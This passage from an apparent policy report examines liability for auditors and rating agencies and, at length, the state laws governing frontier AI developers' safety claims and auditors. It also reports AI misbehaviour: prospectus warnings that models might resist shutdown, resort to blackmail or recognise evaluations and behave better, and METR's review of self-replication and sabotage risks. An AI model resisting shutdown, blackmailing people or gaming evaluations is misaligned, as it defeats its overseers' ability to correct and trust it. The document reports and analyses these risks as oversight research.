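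The economic recovery also makes it hard to isolate the effect of Dodd-Frank. Before any adjustment, average ratings were slightly higher after the law passed, and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 per cent. The researchers found that ratings were too low only after they accounted for the companies' stronger finances. They also found lower ratings and more false warnings after the 2001 recession, when no such law had been passed.

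A comparison between industries is more convincing. Earlier research found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's protected their reputations more carefully in industries where their rival Fitch had a small market share. In those industries, the odds of a false warning rose more after Dodd-Frank, by about eightfold, and investors' reactions to downgrades also weakened more. The changes after the 2001 recession did not follow this pattern. The recovery alone does not easily explain why ratings were affected most where Fitch was weakest.

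Jones, Alsakka and colleagues found a similar shift in Europe. After the European Union tightened its regulation of rating agencies, the agencies inflated their ratings of financial institutions less, but also issued more unwarranted downgrades and false warnings. But *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) reports that Standard & Poor's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable after the act.

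Some of the harm falls on companies when rating agencies become too cautious. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) compared companies with low ratings to similar companies without ratings. After Dodd-Frank, the low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less than the unrated ones, apparently because another downgrade would have been expensive.

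### Did audits get worse when suits became rarer?

Courts made it harder to sue auditors after 1995, which lets researchers study what happened to lawsuits and audits afterward. *The Changing Landscape of Auditor Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) examined litigation from 1996 to 2016 and found that after the courts narrowed Rule 10b-5, investors sued auditors less often and courts dismissed more of the suits.

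They also counted 161 Section 11 claims against auditors, about ten times as many as Strauss did. Strauss thinks the counts differ because theirs included later sales of securities by established companies. Auditors therefore face more litigation than her IPO figures suggest. She also cites James Park, who concluded that the law's protections for auditors screen out frivolous suits but still allow penalties in strong cases.

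If liability were the main reason for careful audits, audits should have become worse as suits became rarer. We can't tell from the number of suits whether audit quality fell. The PCAOB began inspecting audit firms during this period, so inspections may have made auditors more careful while courts were reducing the threat of damages.

Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, looked more directly at the effect of stricter law. They compared accounts audited for an IPO, when Section 11 applies, with accounts from after the company went public, when investors usually have to prove fraud. They measured accruals, the part of profit not yet received as cash, which depends more on judgement. Accruals were lower in the IPO accounts, and auditors charged more for the IPO audits.

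We would expect this if Section 11 made auditors stricter. But going public also changes a company's business and its managers' incentives, so liability may not explain the whole difference. Lower accruals are also only an indirect sign of quality, because an auditor worried about lawsuits might insist on figures that are too low, much as the rating agencies seem to have done.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse shows

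Arthur Andersen is the usual example of an auditor ruined by losing its reputation. In January 2002 it admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about its client Enron, and other clients began to leave. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March, and a jury convicted it in June. It stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

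Andersen's loss of clients supports Judge Easterbrook's view that an auditor can lose far more than a client's fees. But even clients that still trusted Andersen had good reason to leave, because a criminal conviction threatened its right to audit public companies. Nobody can say how many clients would have left over bad publicity alone.

The risk of ruin also did not prevent Andersen's bad audits of Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, which was less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the partners in Houston depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. Andersen had also survived other scandals. In 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company.

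Strauss suggests that the memory of Andersen may still deter auditors, although it is fading. The threat of prosecution may also have become less credible, because only four very large audit firms are left and prosecutors have good reason not to destroy another. KPMG, for example, survived its tax-shelter case.

### Paying pollution auditors differently

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, that tested a remedy that did not rely on damages. Highly polluting factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

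The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not look for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of being paid by the factory.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' readings.
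- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory's pollution met the limit. The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction compared with the normal variation between factories. Presumably some of them found it cheaper to pollute less once they could no longer rely on a false report.

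Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the new system very likely caused these changes. The trial is much better evidence than a comparison of ratings before and after a financial crisis. However, it introduced all parts of the new system together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't test greater liability for auditors, so it doesn't show that liability would have worked less well.

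The auditors in Gujarat had less reason than the rating agencies to be too pessimistic, because the bonus rewarded accuracy and a repeat measurement could expose a reading that was too high as well as one that was too low. This worked because a technician could return to the factory and measure the smoke again. Checking a company's accounts this way would cost far more, and two honest auditors might still disagree about how long Bloom Energy's generators would last.

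## What happens when an AI developer's safety claim is false?

Some of an AI developer's safety claims are much harder to check than a factory's emissions. Records may show whether the developer ran a particular test, but nobody can later measure whether the developer was right to call a disaster unlikely. California, New York and Illinois have nevertheless banned materially false safety claims. Investors can also sue over such claims if they appear in a registration statement, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026.

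### What developers must publish

The oldest of the three laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), from 2025. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed. The governor signed its amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law that July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the other two.

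All three apply to companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

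A large developer has to produce three types of document:

- **A frontier AI framework.** The developer publishes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.
- **A report on each new model.** The developer publishes this by the time it releases the model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
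- **Summaries of internal risks.** The developer confidentially sends a state agency its assessments of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.

The laws don't specify how safe a model must be. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following it. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, as TRUSTe could have done with its annual checks. New York may limit this somewhat, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while the other two states require only a description of the developer's approach.

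### The false-statement rules compared

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research is exempt | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones |
| Banned statements | Materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it; for large developers, also about following their frameworks | The same | The same |
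| Good-faith exception | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the act creates no private right to sue | Attorney general; the act creates no private right to sue |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and outside audit from 1 January 2028 |
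| Records | Keep redacted information for five years | The same | The same; keep the full audit report while a model is deployed and for five more years |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe one occurred | The same as New York |

SB 53 does not state a starting date, so California's default rule for new statutes applies.

The ban covers any statement by a developer, including in interviews and blog posts. It applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses mention only large ones. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law in all three states without facing these penalties.

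The good-faith exception requires the developer to have been sincere and its statement to have been reasonable under the circumstances. This is more demanding than *Omnicare*, under which a sincere opinion is often safe even if it proves wrong. It is closer to a negligence standard, although none of the laws specifies who has to prove that a statement was reasonable. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added California's exception later, while reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million.

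Even the higher penalties are tiny for the largest developers. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. An attorney general might count several violations, but the laws don't specify whether repeating one false claim in ten places counts once or ten times.

The ban could also give developers a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, an objection raised in the online discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where saying nothing is safer. It is less of a problem for the frameworks and model reports, because a large developer can also be fined for leaving out required information.

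None of the laws has a look-back like the one for municipal bonds. A developer releasing a new model does not have to list the times it broke its framework in the past five years. It must report critical safety incidents, but these mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A skipped test or a safeguard left switched off would not usually qualify.

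New York and Illinois require a privately held developer to name any former owner who held at least 5 per cent of it in the past five years. If the developer gives false information in this disclosure, the state can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the error. Neither state expressly requires a developer to correct a false safety claim.

Attorneys general may therefore depend on employees to tell them about false claims. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation, but New York's amended act has no such provision.

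### Which claims can be proved false?

Safety claims can be about past facts, present conditions or the future. Anthropic's prospectus contains all of these.

Claims about past facts are the easiest to disprove. One example is Anthropic's statement, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets. Another is a developer's claim to have run a test that its framework requires. However, proof may depend on internal logs. The five-year retention rule covers information that a developer removes from its published documents, but it does not clearly cover the underlying test records.

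Anthropic's prospectus claimed that the company had strict guardrails and "trusted access programs" designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A safeguard can be gone a week after a developer describes it, so to disprove a claim like this, an investigator needs to know how the system was set up on the relevant date. The claim is also hard to disprove because a safeguard can be "designed to block misuse" even if it blocks very little. A more specific claim, such as "We require customers to verify their identity before using this model", is easy to test. Anthropic also warned that its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) and monitoring might be circumvented or accidentally disabled. That warning would be misleading if the company already knew that a classifier was switched off.

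Predictions are much harder to disprove. Anthropic warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Even if this never happens, the warning was not false, because the company said only that it could happen.

Reassuring predictions are also hard to check against outcomes. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing mass harm each year. If the estimate is right, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. If the true risk is 5 per cent a year, the chance is still about 60 per cent, so ten quiet years would tell us little about which figure was right. A disaster in the first year would count against the developer's estimate but would not prove it wrong, because the estimate allows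 for a small chance of one.

Investors or an attorney general would do better to challenge the basis for the prediction. They might show that managers privately expected a much higher risk, that the developer never ran a test it cited, or that it left out the worst results. These are largely questions of past fact, and they match the three ways an opinion can create liability under *Omnicare*.

A claim that a model "passed its safety tests" combines a past fact with an implied prediction. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic acknowledged that models may notice when it is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a developer knows that a model behaved better because it recognised a test, reporting only that the model passed would be true but could be misleading.

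### How one claim can break several laws

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons. The developer skips the test for one model, then publishes a report saying it followed the framework. A state attorney general could seek a penalty for the false statement, and perhaps another for breaking the framework.

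People outside government can't sue under the New York or Illinois act, but all three laws leave their rights under other laws intact. If the developer has sold shares, investors who bought them after the false report could sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5, provided they can prove scienter and the other elements. If the claim was in the registration statement, Section 11 would let investors sue without proving scienter. If the claim misled customers, the Federal Trade Commission could treat it as a deceptive business practice, as the Commission did with TRUSTe's claims about annual checks.

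Documents required by an AI statute can also help investors prove a securities claim. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) illustrates this with a lawsuit against General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Federal and state rules required it to tell regulators what had happened, but the public heard the full story only after California suspended the company's permit.

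Investors sued that December, and in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let key parts of the case continue. The court found that Cruise's public statements differed enough from the regulatory record to support allegations of both falsity and scienter. It ruled only that the allegations were sufficient and did not decide whether Cruise had committed fraud.

The court also distinguished between two descriptions of the cars. Investors could not sue over Cruise's phrase "fully driverless", because reasonable investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. But Cruise had also claimed "Level 4" autonomy, a term defined in an industry standard, so the court could compare the claim with that definition.

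A frontier AI framework could serve the same purpose. If a developer's framework defines a level of dangerous capability, and the chief executive tells investors that a model is below that level, a court can compare the statement with the definition and the test results. The claim may still involve judgement, but it is much easier to challenge than "We take safety seriously", which is too vague to be false.

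A claim can also become false when a company broadens it. Pao and colleagues imagine a developer whose published report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If its chief executive then tells investors that the system covers everything customers build on those models, the report is evidence that the claim is false.

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public because it is harder to measure against a definition. This is sensible legal advice, but following it would make safety claims less useful to everyone else. A reader learns more from a precise claim because it could turn out to be wrong.

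Companies' internal reports may also become evidence. A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their directors and officers quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Investors could use these summaries to show what the directors knew when the company made a more reassuring public statement.

There has been little enforcement so far. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, 7 per cent more than in 2024 and 129 per cent more than in 2023. That count covers claims about AI generally, not only about catastrophic risk. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies offering companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about possible harms, but such an order is not an allegation that anyone broke the law. In their June 2026 survey of enforcement, Pao and colleagues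 gave examples only from older laws and reported no penalty under SB 53.

### What underwriters now have to check

Three of the largest American AI developers moved towards selling shares to the public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June and raised about $75 billion. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and filed a public version on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the total at $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO.

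OpenAI also filed confidentially in June (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) but then postponed its offering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to address safety concerns first. In November, TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reported that OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027. OpenAI's draft registration statement creates no liability under Section 11, which applies only once a statement takes effect.

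Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risks, while SpaceX had devoted 38 of 277. Anthropic stated that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also acknowledged that it might misjudge which capabilities to restrict.

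The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of their candour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary technical issues, and played down the danger considerably. Investors would struggle to win a case on that basis alone, because statements about how dangerous AI will become are mostly predictions. Extensive warnings also help a company defend itself, since investors can hardly claim they weren't told about a risk described at length. But a general warning that safeguards may fail would not excuse a false claim that a particular safeguard was working.

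Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the banks leading Anthropic's offering. They can be liable under Section 11 for false safety claims in the registration statement, just as they can for false claims about customers or contracts. Safety claims are outside the audited accounts, so the banks normally have to show that they investigated them reasonably. The same applies to SpaceX's underwriters for any safety claims about xAI's models.

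An underwriter probably doesn't have to repeat a developer's biological-weapons tests, but it can ask for the test records. It can also compare the prospectus with the developer's frontier AI framework, model reports and incident reports, and ask the developer to explain any differences. If it accepts managers' assurances that all the required tests took place, it repeats the BarChris banks' mistake. Predictions are harder to investigate, but the underwriter can at least check that the developer ran the tests it cites and did not leave out bad results.

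The potential damages are much larger than the state penalties. Suppose investors learn that a safety claim was false, and Anthropic's shares fall from the offer price of $83 to $82 as a result. If every share sold in the IPO still belonged to someone entitled to sue, the total loss would be $980 million, almost a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Investors would have no such loss if the shares stayed above $83, so the shares' first-day rise gave the underwriters some protection, in addition to the usual cap on each bank's liability.

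The underwriting banks may never pay. Strauss found that underwriters rarely do, and thezvi calculated that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, enough to pay a large settlement itself. But a developer whose model causes a catastrophe might go bankrupt, especially with roughly $900 billion in commitments for computing power and infrastructure. Investors would then have much more reason to pursue the underwriters, who would need to show what they had checked.

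Investors in Anthropic's IPO have until November 2029 at the latest to sue under Section 11. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, so an early audit could expose a false claim in the prospectus while investors can still sue.

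## What must external auditors of AI developers do, and what are they liable for?

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes this as going well beyond the California and New York laws. But Illinois fines only developers, so an auditor whose report proves wrong pays nothing under the act. California does not require developers to undergo audits, but from 2029 it will regulate the people who offer them.

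### What the Illinois auditor has to check

The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois act, which contains the rules on frameworks, model reports, internal risk summaries and false statements. The auditor must therefore determine whether the developer followed its own framework and whether its claims about catastrophic risk were materially false.

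The act does not specify how many of those claims the auditor must examine. Comparing the framework and model reports with the test records is manageable. Checking every relevant statement in a year of interviews and blog posts would take far longer, and the auditor and its client could easily disagree about whether the fee covers it.

The audit leaves out some important duties, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because they are in other sections of the act. An auditor could therefore report full compliance by a developer that had hidden an incident from the state, unless hiding it also violated the developer's own framework or made a public statement false. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework can easily pass.

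The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use that phrase for a detailed body of professional rules, but most of them concern financial statements. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the act describes a profession that does not exist. This affects liability as well as quality, because a court judging a careless AI auditor in 2029 may have much less to compare its work with than the judge in BarChris had. That judge could compare Berardi's 20½ hours of work with his firm's written programme and the standards behind it.

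### Which period does the audit cover?

The act requires an audit every year but does not say which months it must cover. It also sets no deadline for finishing.

Suppose a developer hires its first auditor in January 2028 and receives the report in March. In June it skips a biological-weapons test that its framework requires. It hires its second auditor in January 2029, and that auditor examines only the last three months of 2028. Neither audit covers the skipped test. A sensible auditor would start where the previous one stopped, but a developer with something to hide might prefer an auditor that leaves a gap.

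In Illinois, the duty to hire an auditor begins on the same day as the duty to publish and follow a framework, so an auditor that starts work in January 2028 will find almost no record of compliance with the framework duty. It could still examine the developer's model reports and public statements from 2027, when the Illinois rules on those take effect.

The act also does not require a new auditor to recheck its predecessor's conclusions, and nothing in it expressly requires the predecessor to withdraw a report that it later finds to be wrong. A court might read the act's reference to auditing standards as imposing a duty like the one in AS 2905, but the phrase is general and gives that reading little support.

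### Access and independence

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the act. The act does not mention running the models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that it cannot verify a claim about a safeguard without testing the safeguard, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents.

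The developer may also make the auditor read those materials on its premises, forbid copying, limit note-taking and impose confidentiality. Some of this secrecy is needed to prevent theft, but if the auditor has no notes and someone later questions the audit, both the auditor and the claimant may be unable to prove whether the auditor was careful. The act requires the developer to keep the full audit report, but it does not require the developer or the auditor to keep the evidence behind it.

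Under the independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

These rules allow most of the conflicts of interest that troubled financial auditing. The act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting to the same developer, although a large enough contract might count as a financial interest. It does not stop the lead auditor from taking a job with the developer afterwards. The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, which is the arrangement that the researchers in Gujarat replaced. A fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result only partly solves this problem if the developer's decision to rehire the auditor does depend on it.

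### What the report contains and who sees it

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to make them work;
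- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

A developer could be in substantial compliance overall and still have a serious deviation, such as one skipped test on its most capable model. Readers therefore need the details as well as the overall verdict, but they may not get them, because the developer publishes the report rather than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

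The developer can make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe and justify what it removes. The two state bodies can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions in the version they see too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some of them.

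Suppose the developer removes the paragraph about the skipped test and writes a summary saying the audit went well. The developer could be fined for a misleading statement if the attorney general found out. But the act does not require the auditor to object, publish a correction or warn the state, and the auditor's confidentiality agreement may forbid it from doing so. The Illinois auditor has no equivalent of Section 10A, which gives an accountant who finds a likely crime at a public company a way to report it to the SEC.

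### Illinois does not penalise the auditor

A developer that fails to have an independent audit faces the same maximum fines as one that makes a false statement, but the auditor faces no fines. The ban on false statements applies only to developers, so an auditor that signs a report without opening the test records commits no offence that the act punishes. The developer might have committed the offence of failing to have an audit, if the attorney general could show that the auditor's work did not amount to one.

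The act creates no private right to sue, so an auditor's liability to private claimants in Illinois depends on contract, negligence, fraud and securities law.

A federal law could replace the Illinois audit. The state can designate federal rules that require substantially equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports, and a developer can then choose to follow those rules instead. A developer that chooses the federal rules and breaks them also violates the Illinois act.

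### California's registry of auditors

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the California law and its earlier drafts. The law became Chapter 178 of the Statutes of 2026 on 9 September. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition includes audits of ordinary business software as well as frontier models. "State law" probably means California law, because auditors must list the California laws under which they work. A voluntary audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would therefore count, but an audit of compliance with only the Illinois act probably would not.

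To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, its certifications, the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a warning that registration is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website.

The auditor must give its client a report that sets out the audit's scope, results and evidence. The auditor must also disclose what it failed to assess and any material gaps in the access it received. Illinois does not expressly require these disclosures. The client does not have to publish the report.

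The auditor signs and dates a statement that it conducted the audit according to the law's requirements. This statement concerns the auditor's own work, as BDO's statement about its AmTrust audit did, so a court can check it against the auditor's records without deciding whether a model was safe.

California's independence rules are more detailed than those of Illinois:

- The auditor cannot have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.
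- It cannot audit work that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- Its staff cannot seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
- It cannot assign anyone whom the client employed in the previous 12 months in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The last rule applies a one-year look-back to people instead of disclosures. An earlier draft also required auditors to wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final law dropped that requirement, so a lead auditor can begin negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

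### What survived from the earlier draft

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed a draft that barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports. The final law omits that ban. An auditor that lies would probably still break the duty to exercise objective and impartial judgement, and could be liable for fraud. But an express ban would have been simpler to enforce, and removing it seems to have done nothing for honest auditors.

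The California rule still requires an auditor to keep whatever it gives its client, and any documents needed to show the basis for its results, for at least ten years. That is longer than both securities-law deadlines, so the records should still exist if a claimant sues in time. The rule could conflict with the restrictions that Illinois lets developers impose. An auditor that conducts one audit for both states may have to keep evidence for California that the developer will not let it copy.

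An auditor that breaks the California law can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix or contest the problem. The law does not set a fine or provide for compensation. Removal would still be severe for a firm that only audits AI systems, because the firm could no longer sell covered audits in California.

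Licensed accountants still have to register and keep records, but following their own profession's standards counts as meeting the law's rules on independence. It also counts as meeting the rules on what a report must contain, provided the report addresses the required subjects. Accountants therefore avoid having to follow two sets of rules. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The Board has experience of judging accountants, but it may have to decide whether one understood a test for dangerous AI capabilities.

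In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the bill partly because AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. The final law addresses auditors' conduct, but it requires audit methods to follow recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist, so a careless auditor could argue in 2029 that no suitable standards existed.

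### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 began as a way to protect AI developers from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) examines a version under which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer would have a complete defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

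The committee warned in its analysis that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Under the bill, the attorney general could not modify a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence. A developer would have received legal protection from a certifier that it chose and presumably paid, which would have weakened the certifier's incentive to inspect strictly.

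That version did contain one severe sanction for certifiers. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm, apparently even if the certifier had been careful. This resembles strict liability, except that the certifier loses its business instead of paying damages.

In later drafts of SB 813, legislators first reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed it altogether (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By June 2026, the bill would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The final version dropped the commission and gave a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency.

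SB 813 became Chapter 179 on 9 September 2026, the same day as AB 1405. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must consult working groups on which standards to use, and create procedures for suspending these organisations, taking into account material misrepresentations in their audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor records. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

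The successive versions would have treated an injured person differently. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a certified model that damages a hospital's systems, and a patient is hurt. Under the first version, she would have lost. Under the second, she would have needed enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption. Under the law as passed, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" her case, so the developer can show the jury the audit and she can point out what the auditor didn't see.

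This provision concerns suits over the development, modification or use of an AI system, so it does not protect an auditor sued for a careless report. It may even encourage such suits, since a claimant who loses partly because of an audit has a reason to question its quality.

BSA still opposed the bill in August 2026, arguing that a separate California scheme was premature and did too little to ensure that the designated organisations were competent. We can't yet fully judge the second objection, because the act leaves the criteria to the agency, which hasn't written them.

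### Proposals and promises elsewhere

Anthropic has proposed a federal rule that would give evaluators a more public role than Illinois does. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the developer's most capable models and be entitled to reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish its own review, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. It could publish its concerns freely as long as it protected confidential information.

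This would fix the problem of the missing paragraph, because the evaluator could tell the public that the developer had removed something important. But the evaluator could also be wrong about more, because Anthropic's evaluator would have to give a view on how likely a catastrophe is, while an Illinois auditor mainly reports whether a developer followed its rules.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an outside auditor could still face a deception claim, as TRUSTe did over its annual checks.

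The European Union's AI Act uses notified bodies, the kind of certifier that TÜV Rheinland was for PIP. They assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, but do not audit frontier developers' safety claims. Article 31(9) requires them to carry appropriate liability insurance unless the member state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. As in Schmitt, this duty does not by itself give injured people a right to sue. The National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

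### What outside reviewers do now

External reviews already exist, but they are narrower than the Illinois audit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It considered whether the model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, surviving and copying itself outside human control, or sabotaging AI developers. OpenAI gave METR access about four weeks before release, let it see the model's reasoning, and answered questions about the model's training. METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

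Later that year METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that one of its models would commit sabotage. This was closer to an audit of a safety claim, because METR was judging Anthropic's own argument. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

Neither review checked whether a developer had followed its whole framework for a year. Reviewers who explain the limits of their work this openly help readers and also protect themselves, because a reader can't easily argue that they reasonably relied on a reviewer for something it said it had not checked.

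*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls for audits in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

One proposal for auditing AI developers sets out four levels of increasing assurance. At the lowest, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to the breast implant maker PIP would have fallen short of the highest level.

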